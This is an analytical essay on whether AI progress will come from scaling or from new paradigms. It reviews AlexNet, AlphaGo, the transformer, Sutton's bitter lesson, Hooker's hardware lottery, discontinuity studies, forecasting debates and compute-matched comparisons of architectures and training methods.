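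AlexNet needed both scale and an old idea, which was to have a neural network learn visual features from data. Its rivals relied on features that people had designed by hand, and faster computers would not have made those features better.

### Go, 2016 and 2017

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Earlier Go programs already used a tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. AlphaGo added a neural network that suggested promising moves and another that estimated who was winning. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. A year later, AlphaZero learned without human games, and as Transformer notes, a single algorithm beat specialised programs at several games.

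Arthur Samuel's draughts program learned by playing against itself in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program came close to champion level that way in the early 1990s. DeepMind added a loop between search and learning. The search finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone, the network learns to prefer those moves, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. Each round uses compute to improve the network's play without any new human data. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate AlphaZero's practice games.

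Combining a neural network with search contributed more to AlphaGo Zero's strength than scale did. DeepMind reported that the program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, a gap so large that the weaker player would almost never win a game. A bigger network trained only on human games would have had neither the search nor the better training examples that search produced.

### The transformer and GPT-3, 2017 and 2020

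Attention, the mechanism that lets a model weigh all the earlier tokens when it processes the current one, came out of machine translation research in 2014 as an addition to a recurrent network. In 2017 a Google team removed the recurrent network and kept the attention. The model could then train in parallel, which suited GPUs. The team's larger translation model trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs and outperformed earlier systems that had taken more computation to train.

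The transformer was useful immediately, at a modest size. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that its advantage over the LSTM grows with the compute budget, most of its value came later. That would make it the clearest example of an idea that mattered because it made scaling possible.

GPT-3's gains came mostly from scale. OpenAI kept nearly the same design as in GPT-2 and enlarged it from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion. Its training task, predicting the next piece of a text, was also old, and Claude Shannon had studied it around 1950. People were surprised that GPT-3 could often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Smaller models of the same design were much worse at this.

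GPT-3 is therefore the closest existing example of the missing experiment, which would scale up an unchanged recipe. It is good evidence that scaling alone can produce a broad new capability. However, the recipe was only a few years old and nobody had yet scaled it very far, so GPT-3 is weaker evidence of what another hundredfold increase would do for a mature recipe.

AlexNet and the transformer replaced earlier methods, AlphaGo extended tree search, and GPT-3 came from scaling. In this small sample, replacement, extension and scaling have each worked at least once, and none of the successful ideas was a substitute for compute.

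### Directions that did not take over

According to Transformer, the *New York Times* described Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a neural network from the 1950s, as the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious. By the time Rosenblatt died in 1971, most of the field preferred to write rules by hand, and neural networks would have been on a list of failed directions.

In the 1970s, researchers built an expert system by asking doctors how they diagnosed bacterial infections and turning the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program left out anything the doctors knew but couldn't put into words. The method also couldn't benefit from faster computers, because each new rule required more work from an expert and a programmer. Expert systems had decades of attention and commercial use, so their failure is informative.

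Capsule networks were tried for a much shorter time. Hinton and two colleagues at Google proposed them in 2017 to correct a weakness of convolutional networks, which can detect an eye, a nose and a mouth but don't reliably track how they fit together. A capsule is a group of neurons that represents a feature along with its position and angle. Capsules for small parts each predict the position and angle of a larger object, and the network recognises the object when enough of the predictions agree. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's own chips.

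Neural Turing Machines, which DeepMind introduced in 2014, gave a network a separate memory that it could learn to read and write. They learned simple procedures such as copying and sorting short sequences, but they were slow and hard to train, and no general system came out of them. Part of the idea survived in transformers, where attention is close to how a Neural Turing Machine reads its memory, by taking a weighted mixture of everything stored there. Current systems also read and write external files, but they do it by running software.

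Failures are hard to count. Neural networks failed and came back, Neural Turing Machines failed as a product but not entirely as an idea, and capsule networks may not have had a fair test.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known explanation of which methods succeed (Sutton, 2019). He argues that over 70 years the most effective methods were general ones that could use more and more computation. In the recurring pattern he describes, researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, and it improves. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. Eventually a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes the program, because computation has become much cheaper.

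In his view, researchers keep making the same mistake because a typical project is too short for the falling price of computation to matter. On a fixed budget, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results.

Sutton gives four main examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

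Sutton objects specifically to building what people know about a domain into AI systems. People often cite the essay as an argument for scaling and against new ideas, but search and learning are themselves ideas, and he wants researchers to look for methods that can discover things for themselves. A return to hand-written rules would go against the lesson, but a new architecture that learned more from each example would be consistent with it.

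The evidence also has gaps. Sutton chose his cases to illustrate the pattern, and he doesn't count the general methods that used a lot of compute and achieved little. He also concedes that modern vision networks still build in convolution and certain invariances (such as the assumption that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture). His explanation depends on computation getting cheaper, but according to figures from Genewein and colleagues, training compute has lately grown more because of higher spending than because of falling prices, and spending can't keep rising that fast indefinitely.

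Sutton does not regard language models as a clear success for his lesson. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they use massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge, and that the supply of human text is limited. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. If that happens, language models would be another approach that relied on human knowledge and levelled off.

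### The hardware lottery

Sutton argues that the losing methods could not make use of more computation. Sara Hooker, in an essay she wrote while at Google, argues instead that some of them could not use the particular kind of computation available. She says that an idea wins a "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

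Hooker's main example is the long wait for deep learning. An ordinary processor moves data to and from memory through a narrow channel, so it is poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Researchers had argued since the early 1980s that these networks required massively parallel hardware. But the specialised AI machines of that decade mostly suited logic programming, and the few chips for neural networks were too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market. She calls the eventual arrival of GPUs a fluke, since video games had paid for their development.

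Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. This may partly explain why expert systems stayed popular for so long.

If Hooker is right, the transformer's rivals may be losing for reasons mostly unrelated to their potential. By her figures, a next-generation chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. Chipmakers can justify that only for models with a long commercial life, so they optimise for methods that are already dominant. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. Text diffusion might be better in the long run, but it lacks efficient hardware.

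This explanation is hard to test because, as Hooker concedes, nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different hardware. Slow execution certainly discouraged work on capsule networks, for example, but hardware was probably not their only problem. The 2017 version also misclassified 10.6 per cent of a standard set of small colour photographs, a much higher error rate than the best convolutional networks had at the time.

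The lottery is only partly a matter of luck. The transformer's designers wanted a model that could train in parallel, so they chose an idea that suited the hardware. Researchers can also influence which hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware that does not yet exist, partly to create a market for it.

Hooker also thought that bigger models were already bringing diminishing returns. The image network Inception V4 had almost twice as many parameters as its predecessor, but accuracy rose only from 78.8 to 80 per cent. However, a scaling law with a small exponent would predict gains of that size, and they did not mean that scaling was about to stop working. Hooker's argument about hardware has held up better. It gives reason to think that good alternatives could exist unnoticed, and to expect them to take years to pay off.

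### How often technology jumps

A few famous cases can't show how common sudden progress is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. At that rate it would take 100 years to reach 800 units, so a new invention that reaches 800 in five years counts as a discontinuity of 95 years.

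They called a jump substantial at ten years or more and large at a hundred or more. A jump was "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point. The results were:

| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with at least one substantial jump | 20 |
| Substantial jumps | 88 |
| Separate events that caused them | 63 |
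| Events that caused a large and robust jump | 10 |
| Trends with at least one large and robust jump | 12 |

The ten events include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a new class of superconductors. The researchers picked trends in which they expected jumps, so the 12 trends out of 38 are an upper bound on how common such jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower, independent estimate of 8 per cent, based on big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and a guess that a third of them would pass the stricter test. Even that estimate may be too high.

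Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a substantial jump. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet was a jump of three to six years, depending on how one measures error. The winning error rate fell 2.4 points in a year, from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 in 2011. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points the next year, nearly four years of progress at the earlier rate, so it arrived about three years early. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and ten years is a demanding threshold for a substantial jump in a field that changes this quickly.

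DeepMind reported in 2016 that AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. That is a very large lead over the other programs available, however many years of progress it represents.

Grace (2020) found in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps were much more common in particular features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures (4.6 per trend compared with 0.7). For example, nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram, but were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. A new AI method could likewise produce a jump on one benchmark without a jump in overall usefulness.

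In the other pattern, gradual progress stays hidden until it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they did not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when one flew the whole way at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped suddenly, though anyone following aeroplanes would have seen it coming. Any replacement for the transformer may likewise improve for years on small problems before it overtakes language models on anything people use.

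### One large insight or many small ones

Economists and AI researchers have argued for years about which kind of progress to expect. In 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, debated it on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how minds work might be enough. He argued that a small change in design can have enormous effects, because human brains differ only modestly from those of other apes, yet humans build rockets. A machine with the right design could improve itself, and the small project that built it might pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

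Hanson replied that intelligence depends mostly on a huge stock of particular knowledge and skills, and that no single insight supplies it. Innovations are usually small and numerous, and they spread between firms through trade and copying, so he expected many groups to advance together.

Language models fit parts of both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. The models' knowledge comes from an immense body of text, and a large industry built them through many improvements, much as Hanson expected. But they acquired that knowledge, across almost every subject, through a single, fairly simple learning method, without anyone encoding it piece by piece, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

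Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano expected fast but continuous change. He argued that before any system transforms the economy, a slightly worse one should have a slightly smaller effect, because people will already be trying hard to make money from it. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in one. Yudkowsky answered that smooth curves do not show when a qualitatively new ability will arrive, and that investors often overlook the idea that turns out to matter.

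Their disagreement depends largely on whether a powerful idea has useful weaker versions. Aeroplanes had such versions, and people could have seen them improving, but nuclear weapons largely didn't, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

### Would someone have found it already?

Christiano's reasoning implies that a new paradigm far more powerful than today's methods probably does not exist. It would be worth a fortune, so thousands of capable people would have looked for it, and one of them would have found at least a crude version by now, which nobody has done.

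In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a simpler and far more efficient method has yet to be discovered. His main reason is that the human cortex shows such a method is possible. He expects it to need only about as much hardware as a gaming computer, even for training. He thinks that once it begins to look impressive, getting it past human level would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work.

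Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise great profits. But he gives examples of ideas that could have come years earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He adds that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. He also thinks a simple answer can take a long time to find, as in causal inference, where people were confused for decades before Judea Pearl and others found an elegant framework.

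These examples show that valuable ideas can go unnoticed, but they are weaker evidence that a hidden AI paradigm is likely. Suitcase wheels and baseball bats, unlike AI, did not have billions of dollars of research behind them. A learning method, unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, can be useful when it is only partly right, so one would expect more warning before a new AI paradigm. Chain reactions are arguably the best example, but physicists achieved one within four years of discovering fission, which hardly suggests that they had overlooked the idea.

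Neural networks are a better reply than any of these. Their essential parts existed for more than twenty years before AlexNet, but most of the field thought they were a poor bet because researchers lacked the hardware to test them properly. This considerably weakens the "already found" objection, but it also counts against Byrnes, since neural networks needed far more compute than their inventors had. If his method really runs on a gaming computer, thousands of laboratories have had the necessary hardware for years, so a lack of compute can't explain why nobody has discovered it.

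Byrnes also has an answer to the point about partial success. A system that imitates people becomes useful early because it copies abilities they already have. A system that learns from scratch, like AlphaZero, has to develop those abilities by itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human takes most of the work, and going further takes little more. This is plausible for Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner, but much less certain for science or business, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

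### How long until the next paradigm?

Many people who think that AI needs a new paradigm conclude that human-level AI must be far away. Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years so far will probably last about T more. In one common form, the chance of waiting longer than t more years is

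P(wait > t) = T / (T + t)

The formula follows if the present is a random moment in the gap between two paradigms, so that the fraction of the gap that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The median wait for the next paradigm is then T, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the wait will be shorter than T/3.

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so Alexander's median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median of sixteen years and a 25 per cent chance within about five. Those shorter waits are similar to the time that many believers in language models expect to need anyway. But the distribution has a long tail in the other direction, and the answer depends heavily on how big the missing advance is. With other dates from Alexander's own list of landmarks,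 the formula gives:

| Most recent advance of the required size | Years since | 25% chance within | Median wait | 25% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and test-time compute, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

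The exact formula matters much less than the choice of row. If breakthroughs arrived at random with an average gap of nine years, the chance of one within three years would be 28 per cent, close to Alexander's 25. But there is no agreed way to choose the row. A critic who thinks the field went wrong with the transformer would choose a more recent date than one who thinks it went wrong with deep learning. The list also includes only advances that led to today's models, so Alexander leaves out expert systems and capsule networks, which looked like new paradigms to some people at the time.

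The estimate is also for the next big advance of any kind, which may not be the one human-level AI requires. If human-level AI requires two more such advances, the wait will be longer.

Another problem is that a jump in capability can come years after the invention behind it. In 2017 the transformer was a better way to translate sentences, and it looked like a landmark only after later results. Five years passed between its invention and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that the computing power now exists, so they could quickly train a new method at full size. This is reasonable for a method that suits present chips, but Hooker's hardware lottery suggests a longer delay for one that doesn't. However, the next paradigm may already be in a paper that few people have noticed, in which case some of the delay has already passed.

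Alexander thinks the formula is, if anything, too cautious, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI systems will increasingly help them. He may be right, but he also acknowledges that researchers may have already found the easiest ideas, in which case the formula may not be cautious enough.

He then makes a bolder claim, that a new paradigm would resume the old trend. He argues that laboratories will stay with language models while scaling works, and that if it stops working they will try the available alternatives until one lets progress continue from the same point at the same speed. The best forecast would then be to extrapolate the current trend, whether or not current methods can sustain it.

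Chess ratings rose smoothly even though chess programs changed a good deal between 1984 and 2018, which supports him. Other evidence is less favourable. Grace found that 15 of the 38 technological trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the new materials of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the overall finding a quick observation that needs checking, and the sample favours dramatic cases. Still, if the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, that change of paradigm sped up progress instead of returning it to the old rate.

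Alexander also assumes that laboratories will not take alternatives to scaling seriously until they have to. Transformer reports that even the companies scaling hardest are already privately looking for them.

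## Experiments that compare methods at equal compute

A laboratory looking for a successor to the transformer must choose among candidates long before it can afford to train any at full size. The standard experiment trains the established method and a rival at several sizes, gives both the same compute at each size, and fits a curve to each method's errors. A better constant lowers the rival's whole curve, while a better exponent makes it steeper.

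### Why a small trial can pick the wrong method

Suppose method 1 has an error of 10·C^-0.05 and method 2 has an error of 20·C^-0.10, where C is compute in arbitrary units and neither error has a floor. The errors are equal when C^0.05 = 2, so the curves cross at C = 2^20, or about a million.

| Compute | Error of method 1 | Error of method 2 | Compute method 1 needs to match method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
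| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 7.07 | 10 | About a thousandth as much |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 5 | 5 | The same |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 3.54 | 2.5 | About a thousand times as much |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 2.5 | 1.25 | About a million times as much |

Researchers with a thousand units of compute would reject method 2, because its error is 41 per cent higher than method 1's. With a trillion units, method 2 would have a much lower error than method 1.

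Testing at more than one size can show that method 2 improves faster, even where its error is still higher. Each doubling of compute cuts method 1's error by 3.4 per cent and method 2's by 6.7 per cent. But random variation between runs, or one badly chosen setting, can easily hide a difference that small. To predict where method 2 will overtake method 1, researchers also have to extend both lines far beyond their data.

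The same arithmetic gives some reason for optimism, because a method with a better exponent becomes easier to detect as compute budgets grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that in a world that had never discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM on 2026 budgets. If that is right, small trials delay the discovery of a better architecture but don't prevent it, provided people keep testing unfashionable ideas as their budgets rise.

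### Most changes to the transformer do not help

Researchers have mostly compared the transformer with modified versions of itself. Fedus, Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 proposed changes on a model with 223 million parameters in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They used the same settings throughout and, with a few exceptions, matched either parameter count or computation. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement.

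Many of the changes that helped were minor, such as a different activation function (the rule for how strongly an artificial neuron responds to its input). Others added parameters or made the model slower. Several of the helpful changes came from the same codebase that the team used for its tests, which suggests that some published gains depend on details of the software. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct, though the settings could still have been unsuitable.

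Measuring how quickly an architecture improves with scale requires testing it at more than one size, so Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained over 100 models of ten architectures, from 15 million parameters to 40 billion. The ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale, although other designs beat it at some compute budgets. Performer, which approximates attention so that the compute it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text, improved its pretraining score by 2.7 per cent between two of the sizes, while the transformer improved by 8.4 per cent. ALBERT, which reuses one set of weights in every layer, got worse at language tasks as it grew.

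But one of the curves was misleading. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, had a higher error with 29.6 billion parameters than with 3.9 billion, though Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled the largest version poorly. Developers have since built frontier models such as DeepSeek-V3 as mixtures of experts, so anyone who relied on that curve would have rejected a method that later proved very successful.

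Zhao, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the 2021 exercise with newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They compared 19 modified transformers with an unmodified baseline on 12 benchmarks. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same 23 billion tokens, with compute matched to within 0.13 per cent. They trained the baseline three times from different random starting points, and its average scores ranged from 48.15 to 48.53 per cent, so an apparent gain of a third of a point could easily be luck.

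Six of the changes seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and seven made no clear difference. Among 19 comparisons a few will look significant by chance, and only two improvements survived a correction for this:

- Softpick raised the average by 0.9 points. It subtracts the mean attention weight from every weight and sets negative results to zero, so the model completely ignores tokens with below-average weight.
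- HybridNorm raised it by 0.7 points. It rearranges the steps that keep numbers inside the network within a workable range. At 3 billion parameters, however, training broke down in all three attempts.

Zhao and colleagues also found that methods with nearly equal prediction error can perform very differently on benchmarks. When they replaced the usual attention formula with sigmoid attention, error rose by only 2.4 per cent, but the benchmark average fell from 48 per cent to 32.

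The study is good evidence that few of these changes work as drop-in improvements, but weaker evidence about their potential, because every variant used the baseline's settings. Chen and colleagues found that one variant's better exponent disappeared when it was trained with the baseline's settings. AttnRes, which its inventors at the Chinese company Moonshot AI published this year, lost six points in Zhao and colleagues' test. Either its benefits don't transfer or it needs different settings, and we can't tell which from a trial with a fixed recipe.

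### From the LSTM to the transformer

Minor changes to the transformer might all fail even if replacing it with a different architecture would succeed. The best-studied change of architecture is the move from the LSTM to the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues measured with two kinds of experiment.

In the first experiment, they removed innovations from a small transformer one at a time. Most gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the move from the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold total, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Multiplying gains reported in separate papers may therefore overestimate the total by nearly a factor of three.

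In the second, they trained LSTMs, transformers with 2017-style components and modern transformers at a range of sizes, and tuned the learning rate separately for each family. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the errors and fitted these curves to what remained:

| Model | Reducible error at compute C |
|---|---|
| LSTM with one layer | 39.7·C^-0.067 |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9·C^-0.089 |
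| Modern transformer | 86.2·C^-0.093 |

These curves have the same form as the invented example. The LSTM has the smallest constant and the shallowest slope, and its line crosses the modern transformer's at about 10^13 arithmetic operations. That crossing is an extrapolation, because the fits start at 10^16. The transformer is ahead throughout the fitted range. By these formulas, its advantage is about sevenfold at 10^16 operations and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets.

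Later changes to the transformer barely affected the slope. The difference between 0.089 and 0.093, extended to 2023 budgets, amounts to only about a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, where successive multipliers add, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the gains up to 2023 to the move from the LSTM to the transformer.

This is probably the best experimental support for the replacement camp, since changing the core improved the exponent far more than years of refinement did. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the gap between the exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the estimated total gain of 3,360-fold could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves held fixed at 10^16 operations. Epoch AI also points out that the pattern might change at larger scales. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, so extending them would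 not be very expensive for a large laboratory.

The gains from extensions may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute; one estimates it at sevenfold for 10^22 operations, and the other at 20-fold for 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but if the gain does rise with compute, developers have already found a large gain of this type without giving up the transformer.

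### What estimates of algorithmic progress measure

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to a large collection of past systems to infer the pace of improvement. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

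*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts different benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had not been tested on the same ones. Its estimates were higher than those in the earlier work, at about sixfold a year according to Genewein and colleagues, but broadly consistent with them.

If a method's advantage grows with compute, measured efficiency rises whenever budgets do, even if nobody invents anything. These rates therefore don't necessarily reflect a steady supply of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved only about 20-fold for a model trained with 10^16 operations, compared with 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains mostly to many small changes that stack up. The component tests are evidence against that view, at least for changes to the architecture, because the gains overlapped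 and their total was small.

Another weakness of the statistical method is that it assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at a given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can't properly separate the effects of compute and methods. A critique by Parker Whitfill, reported by Epoch AI, implies that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than one such estimate. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The Epoch AI author, who produced some of them, puts the rate at about tenfold a year when later training stages are included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

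Better data may account for much of the rest. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that replacing 2019 text with 2025 text improved efficiency 12-fold at 10^19 operations, and updating the model design improved it 3.7-fold. Together, the two changes improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so these gains seem to overlap as well. The gains from data might also shrink at larger scales. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps when there is little compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. As in the invented example, a small trial would favour the method that does worse with more compute.

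Some quoted figures for algorithmic progress measure the cost of running models rather than training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities using 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation makes an existing level of capability much cheaper, but somebody has to train the teacher first, so these savings are poor evidence that new methods can reach a new level.

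### Rivals to the transformer

State-space models have come closest to replacing attention. Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared them with transformers in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), using models with 8 billion parameters and up to 3.5 trillion tokens of the same data. Pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks, but they were worse at copying from their input and at learning a task from examples in the prompt. A hybrid in which only 7 per cent of the layers used attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points. That is a good result at a substantial size, but we can't tell from one size whether the advantage grows as models get larger.

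In 2025, Moonshot AI fit scaling curves for Kimi Linear, a hybrid model that replaces three in every four attention layers with a recurrent mechanism that needs less compute. The company reported a compute multiplier of about 1.16, meaning that the baseline would need about 1.16 times as much training compute to perform as well. Growth in training compute would match that gain in a couple of months. Kimi Linear's main attraction is that it uses less memory and runs several times faster on very long inputs. This is valuable to a company that serves millions of users, but it doesn't improve the exponent of the scaling curve.

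Recurrent networks have also improved since the LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues used as their baseline. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Maximilian Beck and colleagues compared a modernised LSTM, the xLSTM, with transformers, using models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM consistently reached a lower error for the same compute. This suggests that the old LSTM scaled poorly because of its design and not because of recurrence in general. But the xLSTM trains in parallel because it gives up some of the step-by-step updating that made the original good at tracking state. Its advantage over transformers may also be only a constant factor that does not grow with compute.

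How text diffusion models compare with ordinary language models depends on whether compute or text is scarce. Shen Nie and colleagues found in 2024 that diffusion models improved with compute at about the same rate as ordinary models, but needed roughly 16 times as much compute to reach the same error. In 2025, Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found that when text is limited and models have to reread it many times, diffusion models did better if given enough compute. Diffusion models learn to fill in words hidden at random, so each pass over the same text is slightly different and they keep learning from it for longer. If laboratories run short of text before they run short of chips, this advantage could matter more than the 16-fold difference in compute.

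In the 2021 tests, a looped (or recurrent-depth) model called the Universal Transformer had a higher error than the ordinary transformer despite using about four times the computation. Jonas Geiping and colleagues had more success in 2025 with a looped model of 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens. It got better at reasoning tasks as they let it loop more, up to the computation that a 50-billion-parameter model would use. This shows the value of extra compute during use, but not that a looped model learns more than an ordinary one from the same training budget.

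None of these comparisons shows a better exponent than the transformer's at large scale. The most careful evidence of a better exponent is Chen and colleagues' result for transformers that grow deeper during training, but the projected reduction in compute at modern budgets was less than threefold. Competing architectures have had only a small fraction of the transformer's tuning and compute, so these results don't rule out a better one. But hybrids that keep some attention already use state-space layers, as the extension camp would expect.

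### Predicting internal summaries

Another way to change the exponent might be to change what the model learns to predict. In LeCun's proposed joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a system predicts a list of numbers that summarises something, called an embedding, instead of the thing itself. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) adapts this to language models. The method suits data with two versions of the same content, such as an English request and the database query that answers it. The model learns to predict tokens and also to predict one version's embedding from the other's.

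Huang and colleagues report that this beat standard training by a significant margin on four datasets and four families of open models. It was also less prone to overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning general patterns from them.

Most text does not come in matched pairs, and the method in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, by Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, does not need them. As a model processes a sentence, its internal state moves through a space with many dimensions. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that this path should be nearly straight over short distances, so they add a penalty that keeps it inside a narrow tube around the expected line. With the penalty, models matched the baseline's accuracy using one-sixteenth of the training data. Huang and colleagues say this directly violates the data term in DeepMind's 2022 scaling laws.

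The saving is large, but a single ratio is not enough to call it "violating" the scaling laws. In those laws, the part of the error that depends on the amount of data, D, is B/D^0.28. A method that needs a sixteenth of the data at every size would multiply B by 16^-0.28, or about 0.46, and leave the exponent unchanged. If the method improved the exponent, the saving would grow with the size of the dataset. The laws also predict error in pretraining, and accuracy on particular tasks can behave quite differently, as the sigmoid attention result showed.

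A constant 16-fold reduction in the data needed would still be very valuable if it held for frontier models, particularly as text runs short. But it would be a success for extension, because the tube is a penalty added to an ordinary language model, which still predicts tokens. Neither experiment tests LeCun's larger claim that machines should stop relying on token prediction.

### Methods found by machine search

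If people have trouble finding better methods, computers might search for them. An early attempt produced the Evolved Transformer, using a program that bred and selected variations of the original transformer design. In Tay and colleagues' tests, it was about level with the ordinary transformer at the smallest size, with a pretraining error of 2.45 against 2.47. At the largest size its error was higher, 1.55 against 1.49, even though it used more compute. A later search produced an activation function called squared ReLU. It gained half a point in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, too little to be significant after their correction for chance.

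Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a more impressive result in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). They searched for a learning rule, the procedure by which an agent turns experience into better behaviour. A population of agents learned in many different environments, while a second process adjusted their shared rule to help them learn more effectively. The resulting rule beat every existing rule on a standard set of Atari games, and it beat several leading rules on benchmarks not used in the search. This shows that a machine can improve on a core algorithm that experts spent decades refining. But the researchers measured performance in games and did not fit scaling curves, so their results don't show whether the advantage would grow with compute.

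A search can improve an exponent, at least in pure mathematics. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses language models to propose and revise programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for that case, which dated from 1969. The saving compounds when larger matrices are split into blocks, so the number of multiplications grows as the matrix's width to the power 2.79 instead of 2.81. For matrices with 16,384 rows, that saves about 13 per cent of the multiplications. Mathematicians already knew methods with much lower exponents, but these are impractical at any realistic size. AlphaEvolve's direct contribution to AI training was a constant-factor speedup of one part of the software, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1 per cent.

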